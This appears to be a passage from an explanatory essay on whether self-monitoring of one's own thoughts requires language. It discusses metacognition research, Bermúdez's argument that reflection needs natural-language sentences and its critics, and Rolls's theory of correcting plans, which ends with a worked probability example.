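# Does monitoring one's own mind require language?

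## What is self-monitoring, and in what ways might it need language?

Self-monitoring, which psychologists usually call metacognition, is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student does this when she decides that she knows a chapter well enough to close the book, and so does a witness who tells a court that he is only fairly sure he recognises a face. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, writes that the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about another language. Flavell thought metacognition was part of social understanding, and that children could not have it until they could attribute mental states to themselves, at about five. Other psychologists started from feedback loops, in which a system compares its present state with its target state, and thought metacognition required no concepts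 of mind.

Researchers also disagree about whether self-monitoring depends on language. Some philosophers hold that nobody can think about a thought without a sentence to represent it. Many psychologists think that monkeys and infants have a form of self-monitoring, and that language plays a smaller role, such as letting people tell others how sure they are. The two sides often mean different things by "self-monitoring" and by "language", so it helps to examine one simple case.

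### An unsure answer

A friend asks Ana who wrote *Middlemarch*. She answers "Jane Austen" (it was George Eliot), feels uneasy, thinks that she may be wrong, and says so. The episode has four parts: the answer, the signal of doubt, the thought "I may be wrong", and the spoken report. The signal might be only that the name came slowly, or that another name also came to mind.

These parts can occur without one another. Skilled typists slow down very slightly on the keystroke after an error, and Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, use this example to distinguish automatic monitoring from the kind that lets a typist report the mistake. Different factors affect the slowing and the report, so a signal can change behaviour without the person thinking or saying that they made a mistake. Conversely, Ana might say "I may be wrong" out of politeness while feeling no doubt.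 The signal can also come before the answer. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, note that people can judge fairly accurately whether they could recall a fact, and can do so faster than they can recall it, much as a quiz contestant presses the buzzer before recalling the answer.

Ana's answer, that Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, expresses a first-order thought, which is a thought about the world. "I may be wrong" expresses a second-order thought, which is about a thought or other mental state, in this case her own belief. The two are easy to confuse because a person can be uncertain without thinking about her own mind. "Perhaps it was Eliot" is a tentative thought about a novel, while "I don't know who wrote it" is a thought about what Ana knows.

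Philosophers call a representation of a mental state a metarepresentation. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of the term. In the weak sense, a metarepresentation is any representation of a representation. In the strong sense, it represents the thing *as* a representation. Someone who copies an inscription in a script she cannot recognise as writing has drawn a representation without taking it to be one. Ana uses a concept such as belief or doubt to represent her belief as a belief, something that could be false. The argument about language mostly concerns the strong sense.

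Experimenters, however, mostly measure behaviour. In a standard task, an observer says whether a faint shape appeared and then rates her confidence in that response. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, call the rating a second-order behaviour because it depends on another response, but they warn that it need not involve a second-order representation. The observer may just be rating the strength of the evidence for the shape, which is a fact about the stimulus. Some brain injuries make people's confidence ratings less accurate without affecting their performance on the task, and Fleming and colleagues take this to mean that confidence has at least some representation of its own. They add that a separate representation is still not necessarily a metarepresentation. A sensible confidence rating, whether from a person or a monkey, therefore does not establish that the subject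 was thinking about its own thoughts.

### Two levels, monitoring and control

Most researchers on metacognition still use a framework that Nelson and Narens built for the study of memory. It divides cognition into an object level, where remembering, perceiving or reasoning happens, and a meta level, which contains a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates its model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or stopping an action.

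In Ana's case, the object level searches memory and produces "Jane Austen". Monitoring detects that the search went badly. Control might then start another search, or delay the answer until she has added a warning.

Monitoring and control are logically independent. A system could monitor its own processes without being able to change them. It could also control them without monitoring them, but it would then have no feedback to determine when to stop. The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. If two parts of a system only exchange information, neither is "meta" to the other.

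Nelson and Narens took the names of the levels from work on formal languages, specifically David Hilbert's metamathematics and Rudolf Carnap's metalanguage, but their scheme does not mention sentences. They require the meta level to contain a model that changes as the object level changes, and their example is a mental simulation. In principle, this model could be a sentence, an image or a single number that rises and falls.

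Researchers disagree about whether a number that rises and falls counts as metacognition. Proust describes a "monist" camp, represented mainly by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, which holds that uncertainty is metacognitive only when a person judges that she is uncertain. "Dualists", including Proust, also accept feelings, such as the feeling of knowing or of having made an error, and call monitoring based on them procedural. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "metacognition". If the word covers procedural monitoring, it is hard to find anyone who thinks the typist's slowed keystroke requires language, and the open question is whether Ana's thought that she may be wrong does. Monists ask only about Ana's thought, because they don't count the slowed keystroke as metacognition.

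### Trusting the report

Ana's words are evidence about her state of mind, but they can be wrong. Nelson and Narens study introspection as an optician studies a telescope, to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. They therefore treat a report such as "I'm fairly sure" as behaviour to explain, and compare it with something objective, such as whether the person passes a later test. Early psychologists instead trusted introspection to give a clear view, as early astronomers trusted the telescope.

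Two properties of such reports matter throughout the debate. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right. The terminology varies. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list half a dozen names for sensitivity alone, including "reliability" and "discrimination".

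*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who believes that she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right, and did get 75% right. She is well calibrated. But suppose she gives the same 75% confidence to every pair. Her calibration is still perfect, but she has no sensitivity, because her ratings don't help a listener tell which answers to distrust. It is also common for people to have poor calibration but some sensitivity. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. They then recalled 49%, which is very poor calibration, but other experiments in the same line of research found that people's advance judgements of difficulty do predict which items they will learn slowly.

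### What "language" can mean

A thought has a content, which is what it represents, and a vehicle, which is the form that carries the content. The content that the station is north of the river can have an English sentence, a Turkish sentence or a map as its vehicle. So although Ana's report is a sentence, and its content has parts that a sentence displays clearly, the thought behind it may not have been a sentence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the general point that complexity in what a person believes does not entail complexity in the mental state of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* discusses this point at length. Fodor did think that mental states have such inner structure, but he thought the claim needed an argument.

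The distinction also matters for Ana's unease. According to Proust, metacognitive feelings depend on the vehicle, meaning the underlying neural activity and how it runs, and not on the subject matter. Ana feels unsure because of how the name came to her, and she need not have consulted any belief about Victorian novelists.

Authors who say that self-monitoring needs language may have any of the following in mind.

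Natural language is the ordinary kind, such as English or a sign language, which people learn from others and share with them.

Inner speech is silent talk to oneself in a natural language. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, presents the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of how it develops. Children first converse with others, then talk aloud to themselves during hard tasks, and finally talk to themselves silently. Much is lost in the process, so adult inner speech is often clipped and may hardly sound like anything. People differ considerably in how much inner speech they have. Fernyhough thinks some people probably have none, though he doubts that current methods could identify them. If he is right, any theory on which Ana must say "I may be wrong" to herself in order to think it would need to account for these people.

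A language of thought, or mentalese, is a hypothetical internal code. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of each sentence depends on its words and their arrangement, but nobody speaks it and it presumably has no sounds. Fodor revived the idea in 1975. Since nobody learns mentalese from other speakers, a creature with no natural language could have it.

Psychologists also posit alternatives to Mentalese, such as mental images and mental maps, and many think that a mind uses several formats side by side. The usual objection to explaining all thought with pictures is that they handle logic badly. For example, the negation of what a map shows cannot itself be drawn as a map. This is a difficulty for the view that Ana's thought is a picture, because thinking that one may be wrong involves considering the possibility that what one believes is not so.

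### Three claims about language

"Self-monitoring needs language" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The *vehicle claim* is that sentences carry second-order thoughts. Bermúdez (2007), in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, defends the version with most at stake for wordless creatures: a thought can become the object of another thought only if it has a suitable vehicle, and only sentences of a public language are suitable. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, object that the process he describes is psychologically unrealistic. Another route to the claim runs through grammar. To get from "John is tall" to "Bill believes John is tall", a speaker embeds one clause in another, and *The linguistics of schizophrenia* concludes that a mind with that much grammar needs no further faculty for representing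 mental states. A non-linguistic faculty, on this argument, would have to mirror the grammatical distinction exactly. A believer in mentalese could grant the point and reply that mentalese is the mirror. (Higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it, raises the same issue about what carries that thought.)

The evidence that would count against the vehicle claim depends on which kind of language the claim is about. If it is natural language, one clear case of a person who cannot use language, aloud or silently, but still thinks about her own thoughts would be enough. Adults who have lost language through brain damage are obvious candidates, provided the damage affects grammar and inner speech, not just the ability to speak aloud. Animals that avoid difficult trials are weaker evidence, because a signal of doubt might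 cause the avoidance without the animal thinking about its own thoughts. If the language is mentalese, neither kind of case counts against the claim, since a patient without natural language or a monkey might still have mentalese. An opponent would need a detailed account of how some other format can represent a belief as possibly false.

The *acquisition claim* is that people need language to learn to monitor their own minds, whether or not they later use language to do it. Similarly, a child may need pencil and paper to learn long division but later do it in her head. Anyone who accepts the vehicle claim for natural language must also accept the acquisition claim, because a person cannot think in English sentences before learning English. However, a person can accept the acquisition claim without accepting the vehicle claim.

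Heyes and colleagues come close to making the acquisition claim. They argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another, for example how to tell low confidence from fear, or what it means when a statement is easy to process. In the experiments they review, participants who saw a series of statements in which the false ones were easier to process began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Telling people something like "when it's easy, it's often wrong" can also change how they interpret the feeling. This is good evidence that the interpretation of a feeling of ease is not fixed, but weaker evidence about language, because the participants could already speak and much of the teaching that Heyes and colleagues have in mind works through rewards, posture and imitation. They call it an open question whether explicit metacognition requires language.

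Studying patients who lose language in adulthood cannot test the acquisition claim, because they acquired the ability while they still had language. Testing it requires subjects who never had a language or do not have one yet: animals, infants, and deaf people who grew up without access to a sign language. Second-order thought in any of these groups would refute the claim.

Young children's answers can also mislead, because a child who cannot *say* that she does not know may still think it. In earlier studies, children as old as six who knew which toys might be in a box, but had not seen which one went in, tended to claim that they knew. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026), the question came instead from a partner who did not know which of three toy animals was in the box and needed the right answer to win a sticker. When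 the partner asked directly, three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials in which a blurry window had hidden the animal from them, and on under 2% of trials in which they had a clear view. In a separate control study, the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question, and the figure for the blurry window was 45%. Meyer and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether the social setting made the difference, and a warm-up had already taught the children that admitting ignorance was acceptable. Still, at least some of the earlier failures seem to reflect how adults asked the question. The result does not test the acquisition claim, since these three-year-olds could talk.

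The modest *aid claim* is that language only improves self-monitoring or communicates its results. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea and colleagues (2014) distinguish a simple, implicit system that many animals use to regulate themselves from a richer, probably uniquely human system for coordinating several people. This distinction is a reason to take the aid claim seriously, because a species that had to pool its judgements would have a use for words like "I'm not sure" even if each member could monitor itself well enough without them.

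The aid claim could be wrong in two ways. If removing language abolishes second-order thought altogether, then language is more than an aid. If removing it does not change people's sensitivity or calibration, then language does not improve monitoring, and only the part of the claim about communication remains. If language does improve monitoring, there is still no generally accepted explanation of how. Langland-Hassan argues in *Inner Speech and Metacognition* that existing proposals require an episode of inner speech to have both a sound and a meaning, but do not show how a single mental state combines them.

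Words are also not always the best way to communicate confidence. Fleming and colleagues review experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people judged visual contrast and, when they disagreed, discussed a joint answer. Partners who were similarly good at the task did best when they talked. In earlier work, conferring had harmed joint decisions when one partner saw much better than the other. That harm was smaller when the partners marked their confidence on a visual scale instead of discussing it.

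## Must a thought be put into words before it can be thought about?

According to the vehicle claim, only a sentence could carry Ana's thought that she may be wrong about *Middlemarch*. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued since 2003 that the sentence must be in a natural language, and critics have challenged almost every step of his argument. Others had tied thinking about thoughts to language before him, and his argument is easier to follow alongside three earlier views.

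### Davidson, Jackendoff and Clark

Donald Davidson made the boldest claim, arguing in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. He thought that believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken, which in turn requires the concept of a belief as something true or false. In his example, a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty, and notices a contrast between what he believed and how things are. Davidson thought that people get the idea of this contrast from interpreting one another's speech, because an interpreter constantly has to decide whether a speaker means something unusual or is mistaken.

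Both steps of Davidson's argument are doubtful. A dog that trots to an empty bowl seems to have believed that there was food in it, whether or not the dog has a concept of belief. Davidson admitted that he could not show that communication is the only source of the contrast between belief and truth. Bermúdez rejects Davidson's conclusion. According to *Review of Thinking without Words* (Butterfill 2004), Bermúdez argues that some animals and infants really think, since they have structured representations and choose actions by reasoning about the consequences. He denies only that they can think about their thoughts.

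The linguist Ray Jackendoff gives language a smaller role, a view he has defended since the 1980s and summarises in an exchange with David Lobina, *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (2020). A sentence, spoken or silent, links a sound structure, a syntax and a meaning, and Jackendoff argues that only the sound is conscious. People can count the syllables of a sentence immediately, but specialists still disagree about how to analyse even elementary meanings. People can also silently rehearse nonsense such as "otkin adarab utal", which has a sound but no meaning. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue has the meaning but experiences a blank, perhaps with a feeling that some meaning is there.

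On Jackendoff's account, reasoning is unconscious because it works on meanings, and the sound of a sentence is a conscious "handle" on it. If Ana says "Austen wrote it" to herself, the sound keeps the thought stable while she compares it with other thoughts or treats it as a hypothesis. Jackendoff does not accept the vehicle claim, because on his view the sound does not carry the thought. For reflection like Ana's, his view is closer to the aid claim, although he thinks that some concepts, such as numbers and the rules of games, depend on language.

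Andy Clark's *Magic Words* (1998) compares words with sextants, compasses and slide rules, which carry out part of a computation or make it easier. Putting a thought into words gives a person an object she can inspect and criticise. *Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (Clark 2005) describes a chess player who keeps losing because she brings her queen out early. She never decided to do this, and it results from many other habits. When she notices the pattern, or somebody tells her about it, she can put it into a sentence, and "don't get your queen out early" then comes to mind whenever she reaches for the piece. With enough practice, she can do without the sentence.

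Clark also uses an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen on chimpanzees. Some of the animals had learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. Only these animals could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, for example that a pair of two cups differs in this respect from a pair made up of a cup and a shoe. The experimenters suggested that the chimpanzees recalled the tokens for the two pairs and compared those. If so, labels without grammar were enough to let the animals compare one relation with another. However, these were relations between objects, not thoughts.

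Bermúdez thinks Clark's account is correct but incomplete. As Bernués and Jorba explain, Clark shows that people do use language to reflect on their thinking, while Bermúdez wants an argument that only language users *can*. Clark's own comparison with sailors illustrates the difference, because the fact that they navigate with sextants does not mean that nobody can cross an ocean without one.

### Bermúdez's argument

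Bermúdez calls thinking about thoughts "intentional ascent" and thinking about words "semantic ascent". He argues that intentional ascent requires semantic ascent, because people can think about a thought only as expressed in a sentence. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026), he lists the kinds of thinking he has in mind: weighing the evidence for a belief, attributing beliefs to other people, having desires about one's own desires, and using logical concepts such as "not" and "every".

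Bermúdez includes logic on this list because, in his view, to think "not" is to think about how the truth of one thought depends on the truth of another. Butterfill objects that the thought that the cat is not here is about a cat, and that Bermúdez does not explain why having it would require an ability to think about truth. Someone could accept this objection and still hold that Ana needs a sentence to think about her own belief.

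Bermúdez gave the most detailed version of the argument in a 2018 chapter. In the form in which Bernués and Jorba present it, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. In the central cases of thinking about thinking, a person consciously takes one thought as the object of another.
2. Something in her conscious life must therefore represent the thought that she is thinking about.
3. Conscious representations are either like language or like images.
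4. The representation must show the structure of the thought, meaning how its parts fit together.
5. Sentences show this structure, and images do not.
6. The sentence must belong either to a language of thought or to a natural language, and nobody is conscious of sentences in a language of thought.
7. So people can think about a thought only when a natural-language sentence represents it.

Suppose Ana has answered that Jane Austen was the author of *Middlemarch*. She then remembers that the author of *Middlemarch* published under a man's name and that Austen never did, and she wonders whether these facts count against her answer. To find out, she has to notice that the author of *Middlemarch* appears in both her answer and the first fact, that Austen appears in both her answer and the second, and that the second fact is a denial. The repetitions and the word "never" are easy to see in sentences,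 but not in a mental picture of Austen at her desk. The same picture could go with the thought that Austen is writing *Middlemarch*, that she is writing *Emma*, or that a woman is tired, and nothing in it could show that Austen never used a man's name.

Ana could also conclude directly from the two facts that it wasn't Austen, without asking whether they support that conclusion. She would then be reasoning about novelists, and Bermúdez's argument would not apply, because it concerns thinking about whether one's evidence supports a belief. Several of the disputes below depend on this difference, which is easy to miss in everyday examples.

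Bermúdez claims only that consciously thinking about a thought requires words. He accepts that a thought can be conscious without being in words, and he takes no position on whether there is unconscious thinking about thoughts. He thinks inner speech is the usual means of intentional ascent, but he also allows for sentences that a person says aloud, writes down or visualises.

Bermúdez also holds that every kind of intentional ascent has a simpler analogue that creatures without language can manage. An animal can represent what another animal sees without representing what that animal believes. An animal that finds one of two food cups empty can go to the other, as if it had reasoned "one or the other, not this one, so that one". Bermúdez calls such abilities proto-logic. In proto-logic, "not" applies to a property, as in "cup: not full", rather than to a whole thought. By the same reasoning,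 a creature without language could have unease like Ana's, and hesitate because of it, without thinking that one of its beliefs may be false.

### Must the sentence carry the thought?

Bermúdez argues by elimination. He considers the possible vehicles for thoughts that we think about, and rules out all but the sentences that people use to communicate. Butterfill points out that this is risky, because Bermúdez himself says that we have little idea what carries the thoughts of creatures without language, and he can hardly have ruled out a vehicle that nobody has identified. Bermúdez could answer that an unknown vehicle is presumably not a conscious one, but this is only a presumption. Butterfill also complains that even if every rival fails, elimination doesn't explain why these sentences should let people think about their thoughts.

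Lurz's *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007) makes a more damaging objection. Lurz argues that Bermúdez confuses either a thought with its vehicle or the vehicle with whatever a person uses to hold the thought in mind. A librarian can keep track of a book by its shelf mark, although the shelf mark contains none of the book's sentences. Similarly, Ana might keep track of her belief about Austen by attending to an image, a word or a feeling, while an unconscious sentence in a language of thought carries the belief. Lurz sees nothing incoherent in this. If it is possible, what Ana is conscious of need not show the structure of her belief.

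Bermúdez's best reply is that a shelf mark helps a reader find a book but not criticise it. Ana has to use the structure of all three thoughts to judge whether her two facts count against her answer. If the judging is conscious, it seems the structure must be conscious too.

One could use Jackendoff's theory to resist this answer. On his account, Ana attends to the sounds of a few words, unconscious processes compare the meanings, and the verdict reaches consciousness as another string of words. She has evaluated her belief and is conscious of the question and the result, but not of the structure that settled the question. This seems at least as plausible as Bermúdez's picture, since people often see that an argument is bad before they can say which step is at fault. Bermúdez's argument therefore needs a premise he has not defended, that conscious reflection uses only conscious structure.

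If the structure need not be conscious, a language of thought becomes a candidate again. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks that correcting a plan takes syntax, though not necessarily the syntax of a spoken language. Bermúdez's position is stronger if the structure must be conscious. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) treats people's experience of an inner monologue as good evidence that some thinking has the structure of language, but the structure is that of English or another natural language, not of a separate mentalese.

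### Maps, wordless thoughts and fragments

Some critics accept that the structure must be conscious but deny that only sentences can show it. A map, for example, has parts, such as symbols for a church and a restaurant, that a person can arrange in other ways. Pictures can also support inferences. Bernués and Jorba give the example of someone who pictures Jan as taller than Júlia and Júlia as taller than Mia, and so sees that Jan is taller than Mia.

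Bermúdez rejected maps in 2003, arguing that a person who wants to know whether one map supports another must first read each map as a statement, and that the only way we know of doing this is to put the statements into words. This is convincing for some thoughts. Ana, for example, needs the thought that Austen *never* used a man's name, and maps cannot express negation well, as the first section noted. The argument is less convincing for thoughts about position or height, because the picture of Jan, Júlia and Mia seems to make the conclusion obvious without any statement. However, seeing that Jan is taller than Mia is a discovery about heights. For intentional ascent, the person must also consider whether her two beliefs *support* the conclusion, and it is unclear how a picture would represent support.

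Other critics deny that conscious thoughts always come in words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues interview people about what was in their experience at particular moments, and some people report "unsymbolised" thinking, a definite thought with neither words nor images. Bernués and Jorba argue that reporting such a thought involves thinking about it, since the person can refer to it as "this thought" and describe it in detail. This is a real difficulty for the premise that conscious representations must be like language or images, but it is weaker evidence against the conclusion that a thought must be put into words before it can be thought about. By the time the person describes her thought to an interviewer, she has put it into words, and she may be reflecting on those words.

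Bermúdez denies that maps can be the vehicle of reflection because they need interpretation. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2010), in *What the…! The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, reply that inner speech needs it too. Inner speech is often clipped, as in "not this way" or "the meeting!", and such a fragment doesn't state anything until somebody interprets it. Even complete sentences usually leave part of their meaning open. In a well-known example that Jackendoff uses, one waiter tells another that the ham sandwich in the corner wants more coffee, meaning the customer who ordered the sandwich. Bermúdez must therefore either exclude inner speech as well or give a different reason for excluding maps.

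Their own view is that language makes people conscious of their thoughts without containing them. A chairperson can make a speaker aware that her time is up by saying "no time" or by pointing at a watch. Either is enough because the speaker knows the situation. They suggest that "the meeting!", or an image, can similarly remind a person of everything she was thinking about the meeting. They allow that someone who reconsiders a sentence she has said or is about to say really is thinking about words. But most thinking is not about sentences, so they do not regard this as a model for reflection in general.

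The comparison is persuasive as an account of reminding, but less so for cases like Ana's, where she has to work out how several thoughts bear on one another. Pointing at a watch would not help anyone check a proof, for example. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente themselves say that people report fuller inner sentences when they think hard about an argument, as Bermúdez would expect.

### The dilemma and Bermúdez's reply

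In his 2018 chapter, Bermúdez granted for the sake of argument that an inner sentence leaves some of its meaning open. He suggested that unconscious processes fill in the rest. Bernués and Jorba argue that this concession leads to a dilemma.

If unconscious processes do fix the meaning, "supermarket!" can express the same thought as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes". This seems to undermine Bermúdez's claim that clipped phrases are usually poor tools for bringing a complete thought to mind and that fuller sentences are better. It is hard to see what the extra words would contribute, and a thought with no words at all might do equally well.

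If fuller wording does matter because it shows more of the structure, Bernués and Jorba ask how full it must be. Frege and Russell thought that ordinary sentences often disguise their logical form. A formula of logic shows that form reliably, but such formulas are long, and a piece of reasoning would need several. Perhaps some logicians think this way, but most people do not, even when reflecting carefully. Bernués and Jorba conclude that Bermúdez must treat inner speech as either superfluous or quite unlike what people experience.

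Bermúdez's 2026 reply to the charge that inner sentences are superfluous depends on when their meaning becomes definite. He agrees that an inner sentence would be redundant if a person first experienced it as ambiguous and unconscious processes then produced a clearer representation for her to reflect on, but he thinks this is not what happens. If she reflects on the clearer representation unconsciously, her reflection is not the conscious thinking he wants to explain. If she reflects on it consciously, then when she runs through an argument in her head she must be conscious of it twice, once in words and once in the clearer form, which seems extravagant.

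Bermúdez prefers the view that unconscious processes fix the meaning of an inner sentence before the person experiences it. She then hears it as already meaning something definite, as she normally hears other people's speech. To support this view, he cites Peter Carruthers's observation that people are often unsure what somebody else has just said but hardly ever wonder what a word of their own inner speech meant.

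Bermúdez anticipates the objection that inner speech still plays no part in fixing the meaning, and replies that he never said it did. He claims that inner speech makes a thought available for reflection, which is different from settling what the thought is. He also doesn't think that settling the meaning is itself a hidden form of thinking about thoughts. A listener usually works out what "Mary had a little lamb" means from the conversation and the surroundings, not by forming hypotheses about the words.

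This is a fair answer to the charge as Bernués and Jorba put it. A reader needs the printed page to check an author's reasoning, even though the page does not determine what the author meant. But the answer does not explain why full sentences should be better than fragments. If a person hears "supermarket!" with a complete meaning, she may or may not be aware of the parts of that meaning. If she is aware of them, her awareness does not come from the single word. If she is not, a definite meaning is not enough for reflection, and Bermúdez has to say what the additional words contribute. He doubts that fragments play much of a role in intentional ascent, so he seems to favour the view that she is not aware of the parts, but he does not develop it.

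The reply also depends on a disputed description of experience. Bermúdez thinks people experience inner speech together with its meaning. Jackendoff, in his exchange with Lobina, explicitly disagrees with the 2018 chapter about this. He thinks people experience the sound and a general feeling that it means something, while the meaning itself stays unconscious. If he is right, fixing the meaning in advance does not make the structure of the thought conscious. Introspection is a poor way to settle this, because being conscious of a meaning may well seem the same as merely having it immediately available.

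Bermúdez also thinks that Bernués and Jorba ask for more logical structure than his argument requires. If Ana attributes to a friend the thought that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant, she is crediting him with several abilities that he could also use separately, rather than picturing what he sees. He can think other things about the church or the restaurant, and he can think of other pairs of objects that one is to the left of the other. The representation of his thought only needs to keep these abilities distinct, and an ordinary English sentence does so because it has a separate word or phrase for each.

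Bermúdez also thinks his critics underestimate natural language. "Every farmer beats some donkey" is ambiguous, since the farmers may all beat the same donkey or different ones. Logical notation separates the two readings, but medieval logicians explained the difference in Latin. Russell explained his analysis of "the present king of France" in English, and Frege used German to discuss how language misleads people about negation. Finally, a logician who wants to formalise a thought starts from a sentence. Bermúdez says he is not sure what it would mean to think consciously about a formula except as a representation of the structure of a natural-language sentence.

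The point about structure succeeds. Ana needs to see which parts her thoughts have in common, and ordinary sentences show her this without any formulas. But the weaker requirement also makes it easier for other formats to qualify. A map with movable symbols has one symbol for the church, another for the restaurant, and a spatial relation that can hold between any two symbols, so it seems to separate the same abilities as the sentence does. Bermúdez can still say that a map shows where the buildings are but cannot show that somebody *believes* they are there. This may be true, but it is a different argument from the one about structure and closer to the argument from grammar in the first section. The remark about logicians is weaker, because it shows where people who already speak a language begin when they formalise a thought and leaves open what a creature without a language could do.

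The exchange therefore shows that the gap between English and logical notation is no reason to deny that people reflect in English. It does not show that they must, because Bermúdez has not established that the structure has to be conscious, or that only a sentence could make it conscious.

Bernués and Jorba consider a weaker thesis that avoids some of these problems, on which a person can reflect without words but needs sentences to be *justified* in her conclusions, since she would use sentences to give her reasons if asked. They doubt that Bermúdez means this, because his 2018 argument concerns how reflection takes place. They also find the thesis implausible, because a person who reasons well without inner speech seems no less justified. They suggest instead that people think *with* words more than they think *about* them. A person may say "Ah, she's home early" at the end of a train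 of thought without having put the earlier steps into words.

Bernués and Jorba give an example of what they describe as reflective thinking without inner speech. A woman sees from the street that the light is on in the flat she shares with her partner, a teacher. She remembers reading on a newspaper front page that today is a holiday, recalls that schools close early on holidays, and concludes that her partner is home. But every step in her reasoning is about lights, holidays and schools. She doesn't have to consider whether one of her beliefs supports another, so Bermúdez can accept the example. Their example of a mother who finds pillows arranged under her daughter's blanket is better, because she realises that the girl thinks the trick has worked, which is a thought about a thought. It is harder to say whether the mother has that thought without words, and the only evidence in the example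 is how such moments seem to the reader.

### Can experiments test the thesis?

Bernués and Jorba also cite experiments, some with young children who rate their own certainty and some with adults who reason while another verbal task occupies their inner speech. Bermúdez does not discuss these experiments individually. He says that data bear only indirectly on philosophical claims, and that it is far from obvious that the participants were engaged in intentional ascent rather than one of its simpler analogues. He adds that more work remains to be done.

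If every success without language counts as a mere analogue, no experiment could count against the thesis. But the thesis does have consequences that people can check. Butterfill notes that it conflicts with the work of the developmental psychologist Renée Baillargeon, who holds that infants form hypotheses about how objects behave and revise them when they get new evidence. On Bermúdez's view, infants cannot do this. He has also said roughly where the boundary lies for thoughts about other minds. He counts representing what somebody sees as the simple analogue and representing a false belief as the genuine case, so a creature without language that consciously attributed a false belief would be a counterexample.

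In his 2026 reply, he draws no equally clear boundary for self-monitoring. A mere signal of doubt could explain why an animal avoids difficult trials, or why a child points to a doubtful face, so a useful test would need a task that a subject could not solve with such a signal alone. For instance, a subject might learn one thing from each of two informants and be equally sure of both. If one informant then proved unreliable, a subject who could think about the grounds of her own beliefs would give up only what she had learned from that informant. This would not be decisive if a subject could learn to distrust whatever she associated with a bad source. But if a subject without language did the same with many kinds of evidence, including unfamiliar kinds, it would be hard to describe her success as a simple analogue.

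Two of Bermúdez's qualifications make his thesis even harder to test. He allows that a visualised or written sentence can serve as well as inner speech, so a task that only occupies someone's inner voice does not deprive her of sentences. His thesis also covers only conscious reflection, so an animal's or infant's success counts against it only if the reflection was conscious, and neither can report whether it was. Patients who have lost grammar as well as speech would avoid both problems if they could show what they are aware of by pointing or drawing.

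## Does correcting one's own plans require a language-like code?

When a plan with several steps fails, the planner learns that something went wrong, but not which step was at fault. In *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness*, Edmund Rolls (2004) argues that people find the faulty step by thinking about the thoughts that made up the plan. He thinks this takes syntax, a way of combining symbols so that their arrangement affects what they mean. He calls these thoughts about thoughts higher-order syntactic thoughts, and thinks that a creature is conscious because it can have them.

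The claim about error correction is separate from the claim about consciousness. Someone could agree that people need syntax to correct their plans and still doubt that this explains why people have conscious experiences.

### Plans for a single occasion

Rolls distinguishes two routes to action. In the first, older brain systems, which humans share with monkeys, learn from experience which things bring rewards and which bring punishments. An animal can learn this way, over many trials, that a yellow light means food on the left. In the second, a person works out a chain of "if … then" steps in advance, which lets her give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

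Part of his evidence comes from patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that represents how rewarding things are. Some kept responding to an image after it stopped bringing a reward, while remarking that they shouldn't. They were monitoring their behaviour without controlling it, which Nelson and Narens's framework allows. These cases support the idea that what people say about their actions can be separate from what drives the actions, but they are not evidence that the verbal route works by correcting plans.

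The theory concerns plans that a person uses only once, just as a sentence can be a string of words that occurs only once. In Rolls's example, if A does X, B will probably do Y, and C can then do Z. Suppose Ana makes a one-off plan for a party. If her brother texts their cousin, the cousin will probably unlock the hall, and the caterer can then bring in the food. Ana arrives to find guests but no food.

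### Which step to blame

Rolls gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Ana's brother sends the text with probability 0.95. If he does, the cousin unlocks the hall with probability 0.6, and if she does, the caterer delivers with probability 0.9. The plan succeeds only if all three do their part, so its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.513, and its chance of failure is 0.487. If the plan fails, Ana can work out how likely it is that a given step caused the failure by dividing the chance that the plan first fails at that step by 0.487.

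| Step | Chance that it works, if the plan gets that far | Chance that the plan first breaks down here | Share of the blame after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother texts cousin | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cousin unlocks hall | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Caterer brings food | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.057 | 0.12 |

The cousin is therefore probably at fault. If Ana then learns that her brother did send the text, the probability that the cousin failed rises to 0.87. Ana can also use the figures to work out which fix would help most. A perfectly reliable cousin would raise the plan's chance of success to 0.855, compared with 0.57 for a perfectly reliable caterer and 0.54 for a perfectly reliable brother.

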